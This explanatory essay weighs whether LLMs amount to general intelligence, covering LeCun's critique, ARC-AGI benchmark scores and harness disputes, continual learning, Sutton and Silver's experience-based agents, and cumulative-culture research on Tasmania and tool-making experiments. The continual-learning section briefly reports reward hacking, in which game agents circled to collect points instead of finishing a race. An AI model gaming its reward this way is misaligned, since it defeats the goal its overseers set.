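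They also lack suitable data. Developers most want first-person video of everyday tasks, which is so scarce that companies pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. Most video does not show what a person did to cause each change in the scene, although LeCun is right that the world has vastly more video than text.

### Models that see, and machines that move

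The simplest reply to LeCun is that frontier models now learn from images as well as text, and some also learn from video and sound. His objection to predicting pixels does not fully apply to them, because many take images as input but predict only text. However, training that rewards a network only for predicting the right words may do little to make it keep visual information that words rarely mention, such as exactly how a towel folds. The test in which V-JEPA detected impossible events and multimodal LLMs did little better than chance supports this concern, though those LLMs are now old.

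The two approaches can be combined. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder, which had learned without language, to an LLM with 8 billion parameters. The combination scored 84% on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos, the best result for a model of that size. If LeCun's method works, one likely outcome is an LLM with better visual perception, which would make LLMs a component of general intelligence rather than a dead end.

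LeCun also cites the state of robots as evidence. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that nobody has a robot that can do a task without being trained for it, or a car with Level 5 autonomy, whereas any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice (IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026)). Level 5 means driving anywhere a person could, in any conditions. Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver, but only in areas the company has chosen, which makes them Level 4. They still make strange mistakes, such as driving in circles.

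Before her few hours of practice, the teenager has spent about 90,000 waking hours seeing and moving. LeCun's point is that she already knows how objects behave and needs to learn only the car. But Waymo's 200 million miles, at an average of 25 miles an hour, come to 8 million hours, nearly 90 times her waking life. Because Waymo's system learned from cameras and other sensors on real roads, learning from text can't explain why it needed so much data. This suggests that current methods learn slowly from sensory data as well.

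Household robots are further behind. In February 2026, LeCun said that no robot could do what a cat can. 1X began taking orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025 and planned to have staff operate it remotely for chores it had not learned. The most promising results so far come from systems that include a language model. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. π0.5 is a vision-language-action model, built on a network first trained on pictures and text from the web. It was slow and often made mistakes, but knowledge from the web, such as where dishes usually go, helped it in unfamiliar rooms.

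Text leaves out much of what a robot needs. But robots also fail because of clumsy hands, expensive hardware and the damage a mistake can do, so their failures are an imperfect measure of what LLMs understand. How much this matters for AGI depends on how AGI is defined. A system that can't load a dishwasher fails a definition based on all paid work, but does not obviously fail one based on cognitive tasks. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles, may never walk or lift anything heavy, yet they generally develop normal intelligence. They show that someone can reason well about the physical world with very little ability to act on it. Because they can see, hear and touch, their example doesn't prove that a mind can do without perception.

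## How well the systems learn unfamiliar tasks

LeCun's teenager learns to drive in a few hours partly because she already knows a lot about moving objects. Anyone comparing two learners therefore has to consider what each knew at the start as well as how much practice each needed. François Chollet based his definition of intelligence on this point in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*.

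### Chollet's definition

Chollet separates intelligence from skill. A chess program may beat every human player, but its developers can get it there by building in knowledge of chess or by letting it play millions of games. In Chollet's sense, a system is intelligent if it needs little knowledge and little practice to become good at tasks that differ from its practice. Leaving out some weights, his formula is

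intelligence = average over tasks of G / (P + E)

P is the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and E is the information it gets from experience. G, the generalisation difficulty, is how far the task goes beyond that experience. Suppose two systems become equally good at a task with G = 0.6. If P + E is 1.2 for the first system and 6 for the second, the first scores 0.5 and the second scores 0.1.

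Nobody can calculate this for a real system, because Chollet defines all three quantities by the length of the shortest possible computer programs, and no general procedure can find those. He therefore created a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), as a practical substitute. Here is a small made-up puzzle in the same style, in which dots are black squares, G is green and Y is yellow:

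```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
in      out        in      out        in
.GGG.   .GGG.      .G.G.   .G.G.      GGGG.
.G.G.   .GYG.      .G.G.   .G.G.      G..G.
.GGG.   .GGG.      .GGG.   .GGG.      GG.G.
                                      .GGG.
```

The solver has to produce the missing output. One possible rule is to colour a black square yellow if it has green on its left and right. That fits Example 1 but not Example 2, where two such squares stay black. A second rule, colouring a black square yellow only if it has green on all four sides, fits both examples but would leave the test grid unchanged. A third rule, filling whatever the green shape encloses, also fits both and would turn three squares in the test grid yellow.

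Most people choose the third rule without noticing that they had a choice, because they already think of shapes as having an inside. ARC relies on a few basic ideas of this kind, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and is designed to make any other knowledge useless.

### From 3% to 95%

LLMs did badly on these puzzles for years. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 5% of the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1. That December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 87.5%, though it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, has since introduced two harder sets.

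| Test | Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

The 95.0% comes from OpenAI's own table, whereas ARC Prize verified the 90.4% and published it in *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

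ARC-AGI-2 still uses grids with examples. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaces them with simple games that come without instructions. In one early game that ARC Prize describes, the player has to discover what each action does and that the goal is to change the volume of objects until their levels match certain heights. The Decoder reported that people solved all 135 games, while the best model at launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. (The 0.50% in the table comes from an April revision of the paper.) Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, so nearly all of the improvement came within a few months.

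These percentages reflect how many actions a model took compared with a human baseline, not the share of games it solved. At launch, the score for a level was (h/a)², where h was the baseline and a was the model's number of actions, with a maximum of 1. A model that needed 100 actions where the baseline was 10 scored 1%. The baseline was originally the second-best human result, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that this depended too much on luck. ARC Prize now uses the median number of actions among people who finished the level.

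The scoring also explains how people can solve 100% of the games without scoring 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. A player who finished every level but took 1.44 times the baseline number of actions would also score about 48%.

### The 99.9% result

The harness is the software that sends each picture of the game to the model and sends the model's action back to the game. In July 2026 OpenAI complained that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the oldest parts disappeared too.

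OpenAI then turned on two settings from its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

GPT-6 Astra gained even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's two features. The adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

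TNW's headline goes too far, though. According to ARC Prize, the adapter preserves the model's own earlier work and adds no information about the games. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly. Sol scored only 38.3% with the same two features, so those features alone cannot account for the 99.9% score, even allowing for the different sets of games the two models played.

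The 62.7% is still the right score for comparing companies, because every model can use the Standard harness on the same terms. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. Chollet told The Decoder that letting providers use their own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but that he accepts it if they clearly report the settings and cost. Outsiders also can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so they can't check what the model carried from one move to the next.

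### New ability, practice or search?

Search explains some of the older results. When o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, it could do well without being a good learner. Search explains less about ARC-AGI-3, where trying things at random uses up actions. ARC Prize found that Astra, using the adapter, took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, but once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

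Astra may have done its searching internally. Its notes described the games in its own shorthand, such as "retract10 to2" for a mechanism it had to shorten. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote programs for one game that planned routes through a maze and predicted where the guards would move. People also plan ahead, but far more cheaply. The 99.9% run cost at least $170 per game, since 25 of the 135 games are public and the test set therefore had at most 110. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses, and estimates that electricity equal to the energy a player's brain uses in a 90-minute session would cost 0.6 cents.

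Practice is harder to rule out. Chollet's formula divides by all relevant experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a model takes in the game it is playing. A company could train a model on thousands of similar games before the test. The Decoder suggested that targeted data and reinforcement learning might account for Claude Opus 5's jump in score, which Anthropic had not explained. Models may also have trained on the earlier ARC puzzles. In late 2025, ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colours in its reasoning, although the test had given it only numbers and had not mentioned ARC.

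The human testers had practice as well, since most people grow up with games and puzzles. Astra also still had to discover the rules of each new game, which it could not learn by practicing on other games. As evidence from outside ARC, OpenAI cites GPT-5.6 Sol's win in a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. That data could have included a great deal about the first Slay the Spire, so the win is only modest evidence of learning something unfamiliar.

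The scores show that the models can learn the rules of small, unfamiliar puzzles and games, probably with the help of a lot of practice on similar ones. They don't show that the models are intelligent in Chollet's sense, because nobody outside the companies knows how much experience (E) the models had with such tasks. Publishing the number of similar puzzles and games used in training would do more to settle that question than another high score.

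ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but not AGI, because the games are small and closed. Each game has a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A new employee, by contrast, often has to work out what her manager wants while the manager is still deciding. ARC-AGI-3 also has almost no room left to measure further progress, because GPT-6 Astra nearly completed it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026, improves on GPT-6 Astra at professional tasks, but ARC-AGI-3 cannot show whether the new model learns any better.

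In October 2026, Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, republished Chollet's remark that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI "by five to 10 years", but Chollet made it on Patel's podcast in June 2024, before any of the results in the table. Afifi-Sabet adds that no LLM has come close on ARC-AGI, which is no longer true. By December 2024, Chollet was describing o3 as an important advance in adapting to new tasks, though not as AGI.

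### Measuring breadth instead

Some researchers think learning efficiency is the wrong thing to test. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that "intelligence" has no stable definition, and that evaluators should measure how well a model performs across many tasks. They show that people on LMArena, a site where users vote on answers, did not always prefer the models with the best ARC scores. That is a weak objection, because people may prefer an answer for its style. But an employer choosing a model has good reason to care more about whether it can do the work than about how it learned to do it.

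Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, published the best-known test of breadth in October 2025. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their test gives equal weight to ten human abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of test results.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
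|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to learn something new and still know it in a later session, such as remembering on Thursday what someone said on Monday. Both models scored zero on this. Hendrycks and colleagues did not count search tools or very long inputs as substitutes, because these work around the missing ability without supplying it. Someone judging the whole product, including its saved notes, might reasonably give some credit.

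The equal weights are also a choice. They would give a score of 90% to a system with full marks for everything except memory storage, although that system would be useless in any job where people have to learn as they go. The scores are out of date for the strongest models, which are several generations past GPT-5.

### The claim that AGI is already here

In February 2026, Nature published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, arguing that LLMs already have human-level general intelligence. Their main point is that people hold machines to a stricter standard than they hold one another. We don't expect an intelligent person to know every subject well or never make mistakes, and we would readily call someone intelligent if she did as well as current LLMs across so many subjects. They also think an ability counts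 even if a system needed a lot of data to acquire it.

This position is reasonable if intelligence is defined by what a system can already do. It doesn't answer Chollet, who defines intelligence by how a system gets its abilities. Also, the score of zero that Hendrycks gives for memory storage would be very odd in a healthy adult.

Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, gives reasons to distrust high test scores. "Jagged" means a system does very well on some problems but fails on others that look just as easy to people. Mitchell cites a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of them are smaller than average. The total is 190, since the small kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details like this made all the models they tested do substantially worse.

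Mitchell thinks many tests hide such weaknesses. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. A network that judged photographs of skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors had often put rulers next to malignant ones. She wants AI researchers to use careful control experiments, as psychologists do with babies and animals. This is good advice, though her examples come from older systems and don't show how often today's models fail in these ways.

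A model's failures are hard to predict from human ideas of what is difficult. Mitchell says that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. That is too strong if it means that AI scores aren't correlated at all, because models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on others, which is why Epoch can combine many benchmarks into one index.

Dhar and colleagues offer a measure of how scattered a model's successes are. Suppose the difficulty of tasks is spread evenly from 0 to 20. One model solves every task up to 10 and nothing harder, and another solves a random half of the tasks at every level. Both solve half of the tasks, but the first gets a generality score of 0.11 and the second gets 0.055. A model that solved every task would get only 0.039, because the formula measures how narrow the range of difficulty of a model's successes is. The generality score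 therefore makes sense only alongside the model's average score.

In a recent example of jaggedness, Artificial Analysis had nine LLMs write code to control a simulated humanoid robot in November 2026. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, always succeeded at playing a toy piano, and all nine got full marks for walking around a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. Grasping was a common problem, so some of this unevenness may come from the robot's hands and controls. A separate experiment with real robot arms supports that explanation. With better control software and the same model, an arm stood three bottles upright in 10 of 10 attempts, up from 5 of 10.

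### What happens when training ends

DeepSeek's model read 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining, or roughly 11 trillion words. That is about 110,000 times the 100 million words a child might hear by her early teens. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages, while the child also learns from her senses and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. Dividing the ratio by a hundred to allow for these differences would still leave the model needing about a thousand times as many words as the child.

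Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 seem to contradict this, since it learned new games from fewer actions than people needed, but the two comparisons concern different kinds of learning. Pretraining changes the weights slowly and needs huge amounts of data. Within a conversation or a game, the weights stay fixed and the model learns from the text in its context, sometimes very quickly. It loses what it learned this way once the text is gone, whereas people can retain quick lessons because the brain stores some of what they learn during the day.

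Henry Molaison was in a similar position after brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953. He could hold a conversation and had an above-average IQ, but he could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events. He would have scored close to zero on Hendrycks's memory test. Few people would say he had no general intelligence, but he could not build on what he learned from one day to the next. Developers have three main ways to deal with this problem in LLMs.

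A longer input lets a model use more of its history. This works well while the history fits, as the difference between the two ARC harnesses shows, but longer inputs take more computation to process, and every model has a limit. Once the history exceeds that limit, compaction has to discard some of it.

In the robot test, each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself in memory files before being tested in rooms with a different layout and lighting. These notes require few resources, and people can read and correct them. They work less well for skills that are hard to put into words, and a model has to identify which notes it needs.

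**Changing the weights.** This is continual learning in the strict sense. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what the network already knew. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind reduced it by adding a penalty to the loss:

loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old task, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it. Training can change unimportant weights freely but has to keep important ones close to their old values. λ sets how strongly the old weights are protected, and if it is too large the network hardly learns the new task.

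Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT avoided the problem in 2024 by making the changes temporary. For each ARC puzzle, they made extra practice puzzles by rotating and recolouring its few examples. They briefly trained a small set of added weights on these before the model answered, and did not keep the weights for the next puzzle. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 53% of a public ARC-AGI-1 set this way.

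In 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues, also at MIT, tried to get a model to retain what it learned. They had it write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. It later answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing the text, compared with 33.5% when it had trained on the passage alone. But as it trained on more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

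Companies also have practical reasons to be cautious about letting a model learn permanently from each customer. They would have to store and test many versions of the model, and anything false or malicious it learned may be hard to remove. Notes avoid many of these problems, so developers may get quite far with them before they need to solve continual learning. How far depends on how much of what an employee learns in the first year of a job can be written down.

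### Learning from experience

Rich Sutton thinks LLMs have a more fundamental problem than memory. On Patel's podcast in September 2025, he argued that an intelligent system should learn to predict what will happen, but LLMs learn to predict what a person would say. A baby who pushes a cup off a table can learn from her surprise when it falls. Pretraining also gives a model no goal in the world, and Sutton says that without a goal, no action is better than another. Patel replied that imitation could give a model a useful starting point for learning by trial and error.

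Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards partly supports Patel's view, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts and has a goal, though a narrow one. Sutton's criticism still applies to models in use, because when a task ends they usually lose what they learned from a failed attempt.

David Silver and Sutton described their alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* in April 2025. They propose agents that:

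- learn over months or years instead of in short, separate conversations
- act in the world and observe it directly, instead of only exchanging text with people
- get rewards from results, such as a user's heart rate or exam marks, instead of from people's opinions of an answer
- plan in whatever way works, even if it doesn't resemble human reasoning.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues mainly that a system trained to imitate people will inherit their mistakes, and can discover that a common belief is wrong only by testing it. The paper cites AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics that started with about 100,000 proofs based on human work and generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. AlphaProof supports the case for learning from experience, but it also shows the value of human data, since it started with proofs based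 on mathematicians' work.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to develop AI without human data. Its best precedent is his AlphaZero, which beat the leading chess program Stockfish without learning from human games. Transformer notes that AlphaZero's way of learning might carry over to protein folding, though its chess tricks would not. The company has no product yet and probably won't for a long time.

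AlphaZero is an awkward precedent for anyone who accepts Chollet's definition, because it needed so much practice. It played 44 million games of chess against itself in training, while a person who played 20 games a day for 50 years would play 365,000. AlphaZero could learn this way because a computer can simulate chess perfectly and very fast, and every game ends with a clear result. Nobody has a simulator like that for running a school, where the effects of a decision may take years to appear and teachers may disagree about whether those effects are good. For tasks like this, Silver's approach needs either far better simulations or a system that learns from much less experience than AlphaZero did.

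In Transformer, Adam Marblestone raises a different concern, which is that a system learning only from rewards starts without human values. An LLM picks up a rough version of them from the text it reads, and developers can then adjust that version. Researchers at OpenAI once trained agents to race boats in a video game where hitting targets earned points. The agents went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Silver and Sutton would let people's feedback adjust the reward as the agent learns, which would help if someone noticed such behaviour in time.

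## How language and communication built human technology

Nobody works out how to build a kayak, let alone a phone, just from their own successes and failures. People depend on methods that others developed, often over many generations. Anthropologists use the term "cumulative culture" for knowledge and technology that build up beyond what one person could invent alone. Michael Tomasello, Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich are the best-known researchers who think it explains human technology better than individual brilliance does.

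### The thesis

Tomasello compares culture to a ratchet. Someone improves a tool, other people copy the improvement accurately enough to keep it, and the next improvement starts from there. Chimpanzees use tools too, and different groups have different habits, but most of their techniques seem to be ones that a single clever chimpanzee could discover. On this view, people differ from other apes more in how well they copy and teach than in how well they invent things.

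In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same set of problems to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantities and causes. On problems that required learning from someone else or understanding that person's intentions, the children got about twice as many right as the chimpanzees. The testers were human, which may have given the children an advantage.

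*The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016) summarizes Henrich's argument that people can live in so many habitats because of the tools and institutions that cumulative culture has produced, not because each person is so smart. One of Henrich's examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people made flour from a fern called nardoo. The explorers ate nardoo too, but the way they prepared it probably left in an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

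### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned the thesis into a model in which the number of learners matters even if everyone is equally intelligent. Each person has some level of skill at, say, making arrows. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most end up worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment. In one generation, the average skill changes by

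−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far the most common result of copying falls short of the original, β is the spread of the learners' attempts, and N is the number of people who can learn from one another. The constant 0.577 comes from the lopsided bell curve Henrich uses for the attempts.

Copying lowers the average, and choosing the best person to copy raises it. In a group of 10, the best person is typically 2.3β above the average. In a group of 1,000, the best is 6.9β above it. The average skill grows only if this advantage outweighs the loss in copying, which requires

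N > e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α/β is 7, the threshold is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. With fewer learners, skill declines every generation until people are left with a version that is easier to copy. The table shows how the threshold depends on the difficulty of the skill, and what happens if a population of 4,000 learners falls to 1,000.

| α/β | Learners needed | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
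|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9β | +2.5β |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9β | +0.5β |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9β | −0.5β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1β | −1.5β |

The fall in numbers only slows progress in the easier skills, but a skill with a ratio of 8 goes from improving to declining. The model also predicts that it helps if learners interpret the same demonstration in different ways, because β is then larger and the next generation has more lucky improvements to copy.

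Language could matter here by making copying more accurate. If better teaching lowers α/β from 8 to 7, a group needs only about a third as many learners to keep the skill. But teaching can also make everyone do the task the same way. If it halves both α and β, the ratio doesn't change, and the group needs as many learners as before.

### What happened in Tasmania

People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when a land bridge joined it to Australia. Rising seas cut it off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools and equipment. Aboriginal people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and many kinds of nets. The Tasmanians had no bone tools, though their ancestors had made them. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools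 from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years or so.

Henrich thinks that isolation made the group of people learning from one another too small to keep the harder skills. He starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact, leaves out children, and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which gives a group size (N) of about 800 to 1,000. The Tasmanians' stone tools improved slightly over the same period, which fits the model if stone tools were easier to copy.

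Henrich compares the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego to answer the objection that the Tasmanians may not have needed the other tools. The Fuegians lived on similar food in a colder climate, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven different tools. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, who lived on two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland, had food-getting tools about as simple as the Tasmanians'.

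Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute the archaeological evidence. Bone points are the only artefacts that the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. After the Tasmanians stopped making them, they still wove baskets, built bark canoes, mined ochre, and learned long songs and dances. This is a serious objection because the model predicts that a shrinking group loses its hardest skills and keeps its easy ones. Henrich suggests that the Tasmanians had used bone tools to sew warm clothing, a harder skill that they may have lost at the same time. This is difficult to check because clothing seldom survives in the ground.

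Even the claim that the Tasmanians stopped fishing is uncertain. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and Henrich first presents this as the most striking loss. But he also mentions the archaeologist Everett Bassett's suggestion that the bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished.

### The mathematical objections

Henrich's result depends on people copying the most skilled person. In simulations by Vaesen and colleagues, group size made no difference when children copied only their parents or when everyone copied the most common behaviour. Several studies of small societies suggest that children learn most skills from their parents. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that people learn first from their parents and later from someone more successful. Aka foragers in central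 Africa, for example, learn from great hunters.

Henrich's original paper already included a version of the model in which people copy the best person only some of the time. Skill changed more slowly in this version, but the threshold stayed the same. That result depends on the assumption that children lose no skill on average when they copy their parents. If they do lose skill, the threshold rises steeply, because everyone loses skill in copying but only some people gain from copying the best person. If α/β is 7 and half of the learners copy their parents, the group needs about 380,000 learners instead of 616. This supports the objection by Vaesen and colleagues, unless most people eventually switch to copying someone more successful.

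Another problem is that researchers define complexity differently. Henrich in effect calls a skill complex if it is hard to copy, while others count a tool's parts or look at how the parts depend on one another. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* points out that the theory would be more convincing if models using different definitions agreed. But Vaesen and colleagues report that under one definition based on how parts depend on one another, group size has an effect only under some conditions. They also object that a group with fewer experts could practise more.

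Comparisons between societies give the theory little support. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation, and six of them found no effect. The theory has more support among farmers than among foragers. In a sample of 40 farming and herding groups, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues found that larger populations had more varied and more complex tools (*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, 2013). According to *Expanding the causal menu*, the risk of running out of food seems to predict complex tools among hunter-gatherers better than population density does.

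Henrich and colleagues answer that these studies counted the wrong people. In the model, N is the number of people who share information, and a small band may belong to a large network of bands that visit one another. This reading of the model is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute until someone measures those networks. Henrich and colleagues leave the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and say that little depends on this one case. The model shows how the number of learners could affect technology, but Tasmania is weak evidence that it did.

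### Do larger groups keep harder skills?

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers decide who can learn from whom. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes the design. The players watched a short video on making the tools and then drew an arrowhead or a fishing net in each of 15 rounds. The net was much harder. Between rounds they could learn from others in their group.

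The second column below gives the share of groups in which someone was still making nets at the end. The third gives the share expected if each player had a 20% chance of doing so, regardless of group size. *Derex et al. reply* (2014) estimated that 20% from the data.

| Group size | Groups still making nets | Expected from a fixed 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 15 (47%) | 36% |
| 4 | 7 of 12 (58%) | 59% |
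| 8 | 10 of 12 (83%) | 83% |
| 16 | 11 of 12 (92%) | 97% |

The larger groups were better at keeping the harder skill, but the two columns are very similar. A group of 16 is more likely than a group of two to include someone who can make a net, even if nobody helps anyone else. In *Group size and cultural complexity*, Andersson and Read (2014) went further and concluded from the same data that larger groups did worse than they should have. Derex showed that their calculation wrongly treated the members of a group as independent. He also argued that, in the theory, group size is supposed to work by providing more chances, which is right for keeping a skill. But the experiment did not establish that individuals learned more in larger groups, since that effect was not statistically significant.

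Kempe and Mesoudi give better evidence of learning in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*. They had 80 people solve jigsaw puzzles in chains, with each generation seeing the previous one's work. Performance improved down the chain when people could see three earlier attempts, but not when they could see only one. In other experiments, folk tales did not become more complex in larger groups, and paper planes did not fly further when people could see more earlier designs.

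More contact between people isn't always better for technology. Derex and Boyd asked fully connected and less connected groups to develop a virtual remedy for a virus by improving and combining ingredients, as Electronic Specifier's *More connectivity does not always lead to more complex technology* reports. The less connected groups kept a wider range of approaches in use, so they had more to combine later. A fully connected group tends to settle early on whatever is working best at the time.

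### The wheel that people improved without understanding it

In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested whether a technology can improve while its users' understanding stays the same. Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a sloping rail as fast as possible by moving four weights along its spokes. The wheel goes faster if the weights are close to the axle, because it then turns more easily, and if its centre of mass is positioned to give it a better start.

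The participants worked in chains of five. Each had several attempts and could see what the previous person had done. To measure understanding separately from the wheel's speed, the researchers showed participants ten pairs of wheels and asked them to predict which wheel in each pair would be faster. Five pairs differed in how far the weights were from the axle and five in the centre of mass. The wheels got faster down the chains, but people's predictions did not get better.

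Written explanations can spread mistakes as well as insights. In another version of the experiment, each person could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. Most theories covered only one of the two factors. People who received a theory tried fewer arrangements, and some understood the factor their theory left out less well as a result.

These results support Henrich's claim that people can improve something by copying what works, and *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* presents them as such in its overview of the field. But they show only that understanding is unnecessary in one task, where small changes to four weights gradually produce a better wheel. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* cites a later study with the same kind of wheel in which people who understood it better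 improved it more. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* adds that the participants had learned some physics at school and worked at a screen, which is very different from making a bow and poisoned arrows to feed a family.

### What speech adds to watching

The wheel chains needed almost no language, so language must add something else if it matters for technology. Teaching is the best-tested possibility. In 2015 Thomas Morgan and colleagues had 184 adults learn to strike sharp flakes from a stone, as toolmakers were doing 2.5 million years ago. Some learners had only finished flakes to study, and some watched a toolmaker at work. Others had a teacher who could help them directly, gesture, or also speak. The researchers measured the results in six ways. Teaching helped, and it helped most when the teacher could speak. Watching alone was hardly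 better than studying the flakes.

The teachers who spoke could also use gestures. In *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018) tested speech and gestures separately and found that people taught by speech alone did worse than people taught by gestures alone or by both together. The participants in both experiments were modern adults who had used language all their lives, so neither experiment can show how well people without language would have taught one another.

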